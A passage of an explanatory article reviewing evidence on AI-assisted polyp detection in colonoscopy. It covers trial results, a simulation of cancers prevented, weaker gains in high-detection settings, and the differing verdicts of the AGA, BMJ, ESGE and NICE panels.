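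England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to pay for, assessed each product separately in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) and found that none significantly increased the detection of advanced adenomas. This doesn't contradict the pooled result, because dividing the trials among ten products leaves too few patients to detect such a small gain with any one of them. But the lower end of the interval around the pooled ratio is only 1.02, so the gain in advanced lesions could be close to zero.

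### From adenomas to cancers

No trial has measured whether AI in colonoscopy prevents cancer. To estimate it, Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 for ten years after screening. The table gives the results for people screened directly by colonoscopy, with the deaths taken from the ESGE statement:

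| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer |
| People needing surveillance colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,282 | 637 more (the panels quote 635) |

Surveillance colonoscopies are repeat examinations that doctors recommend after finding certain polyps. The interval for the difference in cancers runs from 43 fewer to 21 more per 10,000. That is about four times as wide as chance among 100,000 simulated people would produce, so simulating more people wouldn't narrow it much. Most of the width presumably comes from uncertainty about the model's inputs.

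The most important of these is the link between adenoma detection and cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients have fewer patients who later develop cancer. A common estimate is 3 percent fewer such cancers for each extra percentage point in the detection rate. The simulation took its link from a similar observational study. Its figure of 11 cancers therefore depends on the assumption that the surrogate works for AI as it does for doctors, and isn't evidence for that assumption.

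The clinical experts who advised NICE doubted that detecting more polyps with AI helps patients as much as a doctor's high detection rate does. Doctors with high detection rates probably examine the bowel more carefully and see more of its surface, whereas a program can only mark what the camera shows. The experts also thought that doctors rarely miss large polyps, so AI would mainly add small ones. One of them estimated that less than 0.1 percent of polyps under 5 mm ever become cancer.

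That figure allows a rough check on the simulation. In the trials, AI added 0.22 adenomas per colonoscopy, or 2,200 per 10,000 people. If all of these were under 5 mm, removing them would prevent at most about two cancers. Most of the other nine cancers prevented in the simulation would have to come from larger or more advanced growths. The trials found about 100 extra advanced adenomas per 10,000 colonoscopies, so about 9 percent of those would have to become cancer within ten years. That is possible, but it means most of the modelled benefit depends on the gain in advanced adenomas, which is the least certain part of the trial evidence.

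In the simulation, AI reduced cancers from 582 to 577 per 10,000 among people who have a colonoscopy because a stool test found blood. It also led to 82 more people needing surveillance. Both effects are smaller than in direct screening, because more than half of these people need surveillance anyway. But only about 16 extra people are under surveillance for each cancer prevented, compared with 58 in direct screening. The interval for the reduction in cancers again includes zero.

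### When doctors already find most adenomas

Results varied widely between trials around the 8-point average. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of 48 trials. In 15 of them, doctors working without AI found adenomas in fewer than 30 percent of patients. When the patients in those 15 trials are added together, the rate rose from 22 percent without AI to 30 percent with it. In the eight trials where the rate without AI was above 50 percent, it rose from 61.2 to 62.7 percent.

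These simple sums exaggerate the contrast, because some trials are in the high group only because their comparison group happened to do well. One Spanish trial also supplies more than half of the patients in that group. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the common practice of applying one ratio to every starting detection rate. Shinozaki and colleagues estimate that the program ENDO-AID multiplies the adenoma detection rate by 1.26, CAD EYE by 1.18 and GI Genius by 1.15. To convert these ratios into numbers of patients, they apply the same ratio to starting rates of 25, 35 and 50 percent. If the ratio shrinks as the starting rate rises, this overstates the benefit in clinics with the highest starting rates.

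*Efficacy of Computer‐Aided Detection System on Adenomatous and Serrated Lesion Detection During Colonoscopy* (Sekiguchi, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI under these conditions, in which doctors who had each done at least 500 colonoscopies screened 1,373 people in the Asia-Pacific region. The adenoma detection rate was 54.7 percent with AI and 53.9 percent without. The interval for the difference, about −4 to +6 points, rules out the pooled gain of 8 points in these clinics. Advanced adenomas were less common with AI (5.5 against 7.6 percent), though chance could explain that difference.

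But AI did help doctors find more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and can also become cancer. Doctors found them in 9.0 percent of patients when using AI and in 6.0 percent without it. The finding needs confirmation, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio starts at 1.03, just above the value of 1 that means no difference, and this was one of several secondary outcomes. Experts at NICE had worried that AI might not help with these lesions, and NICE's review found no significant gain for any product.

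*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals. The adenoma detection rate was 58.5 percent with AI and 53.3 percent without, a difference of 5.2 percentage points with an interval of −0.1 to 10.5. Sessile serrated lesions were detected slightly less often with AI. Colonoscopies with AI found 0.21 more adenomas per procedure, of which 0.16 were 5 mm or smaller, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

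The trial's main conclusion is that AI was non-inferior, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Non-inferiority was worth showing in the MASAI trial because AI saved nearly half the readings. In this trial, the doctor did the same examination with an extra alarm running, and it took 0.8 minutes longer. Showing that a detection aid finds at most 10 points fewer adenomas gives a hospital no reason to buy it.

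Hsu and colleagues also measured the burden of follow-up. Under American guidelines, 10.4 percent of patients in the AI group were due another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2 percent in the other group. Under European guidelines, which have a single intensive interval of three years, the shares were 18.4 and 17.9 percent. The extra surveillance therefore depends partly on follow-up guidelines, which panels can change. The AGA has called for those intervals to be reassessed as AI finds more polyps.

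The results for patients with positive stool tests are clearer, because two trials made advanced lesions their main outcome. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* reports that the Spanish trial of 3,213 patients found advanced lesions in 34.8 percent of patients examined with AI and 34.6 percent of those examined without it. In *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, Puig and Pellisé (2026) describe a newer Italian trial of more than 1,000 patients, in which doctors using AI also found more adenomas but no more advanced ones. They suggest a ceiling effect, where good doctors leave little for AI to add.

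AI can add little even when the starting detection rate is low. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a trial of 914 patients whose doctors had more than ten years of experience. The detection rate was 32.9 percent without AI and 34.5 percent with it. The doctors' experience may matter as well as the starting rate. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies had a detection rate of 47.9 percent without AI and 58.0 percent with it, while senior doctors gained less. However, NICE's review found that studies of the effect of experience had conflicting results.

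### Four panels and their verdicts

The BMJ, a medical journal, published its own guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). With the AGA, ESGE and NICE, that makes four panels that judged AI detection within about a year:

| Panel | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AGA, 2025 | No recommendation for or against | Very low certainty about cancers and deaths, more surveillance, cost |
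| BMJ, 2025 | Weak recommendation against routine use | Small and uncertain benefit, burdens likely for many patients |
| ESGE, 2025 | Weak recommendation for use in screening and surveillance | A possible reduction in cancers and deaths outweighs the burden |
| NICE, 2026 | Six products allowed for four years while companies collect evidence | More adenomas found, but uncertain effect on cancer and cost |

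The AGA, BMJ and ESGE panels reached different verdicts from the same data. All three used the same simulation, and they either cite the same 11 cancers and 2 deaths or describe these figures in words. The ESGE panel worked from evidence tables that the BMJ team supplied. Sultan, the first author of the AGA guideline, is also an author of the BMJ guideline and the simulation.

The ESGE vote shows the source of the disagreement clearly, because members chose between two written statements that both described the evidence as weak. The statement in favour gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer and death, while the one against gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and the removal of polyps that would never have caused harm. Thirteen members voted in favour and six against.

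Net benefit reasoning can quantify this choice. In the simulation, 635 more people need surveillance to prevent 11 cancers, or about 58 for each cancer. The AI is worthwhile only to someone who would accept 58 people having extra colonoscopies to spare one person bowel cancer, which corresponds to a threshold probability of 11/(11 + 635), or 1.7 percent. About 320 more people need surveillance for each death prevented.

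All of this assumes that AI would really prevent the 11 cancers. If the extra adenomas are nearly all tiny and AI prevents only two cancers per 10,000, the number of people under surveillance for each cancer prevented rises to about 320, and many more people would say no. A panel member can therefore vote against AI because they have a low tolerance for extra colonoscopies or because they doubt the surrogate. The published reasons mostly mix the two. Foroutan and colleagues describe the benefit as "small and uncertain", and more trials of adenoma detection would do little to change either judgement.

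In both statements, ESGE also claimed that "most well-informed patients" would agree, which can't be true of both. Patients in earlier research valued lower mortality and worried about anxiety, overdiagnosis and frequent surveillance, but the BMJ team found no study that had asked patients about AI detection. A survey that gave patients the figures of 11, 2 and 635 would cost little compared with another trial, and the panels would probably learn more from it.

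The panels disagreed partly because they considered different questions. The BMJ panel considered an individual patient and left costs for a later update, while the AGA panel included costs. NICE had to decide for a whole health service, and its economic model produced favourable but weakly supported estimates. Nearly every product was cheaper and more effective than standard colonoscopy, but the differences were small, and each had only about a 50 percent probability of being cost-effective at the prices the health service normally accepts.

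The model also had gaps that probably favoured AI. For some products it applied the overall rise in adenoma detection to advanced adenomas too, and it left out the extra surveillance that follows when doctors find many polyps. It also assumed that every later colonoscopy would take place without AI, which probably worked against AI. Some committee members noted that small changes to the assumptions could reverse the result.

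Unlike the other panels, NICE allowed the products on condition that companies measure the effects. Four other products, three of which had not shown a significant rise in adenoma detection, are limited to research. So are all uses in people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, because most trials excluded them. Statistical significance served as a minimum requirement in these decisions, and NICE still wanted evidence on cancers from the products that met it.

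The companies must now collect detection rates by type and size of polyp, cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy, and changes in patients' care. The cancers will be difficult to study within four years. In the simulation, cancers after colonoscopy fall from 34 per 10,000 without AI to 23 with it. Even if that is correct, a study would need about 37,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Advanced lesions are more practical to study, because about 12,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise in their detection rate from 11.5 to 12.7 percent, and the results would be available soon after the examinations.
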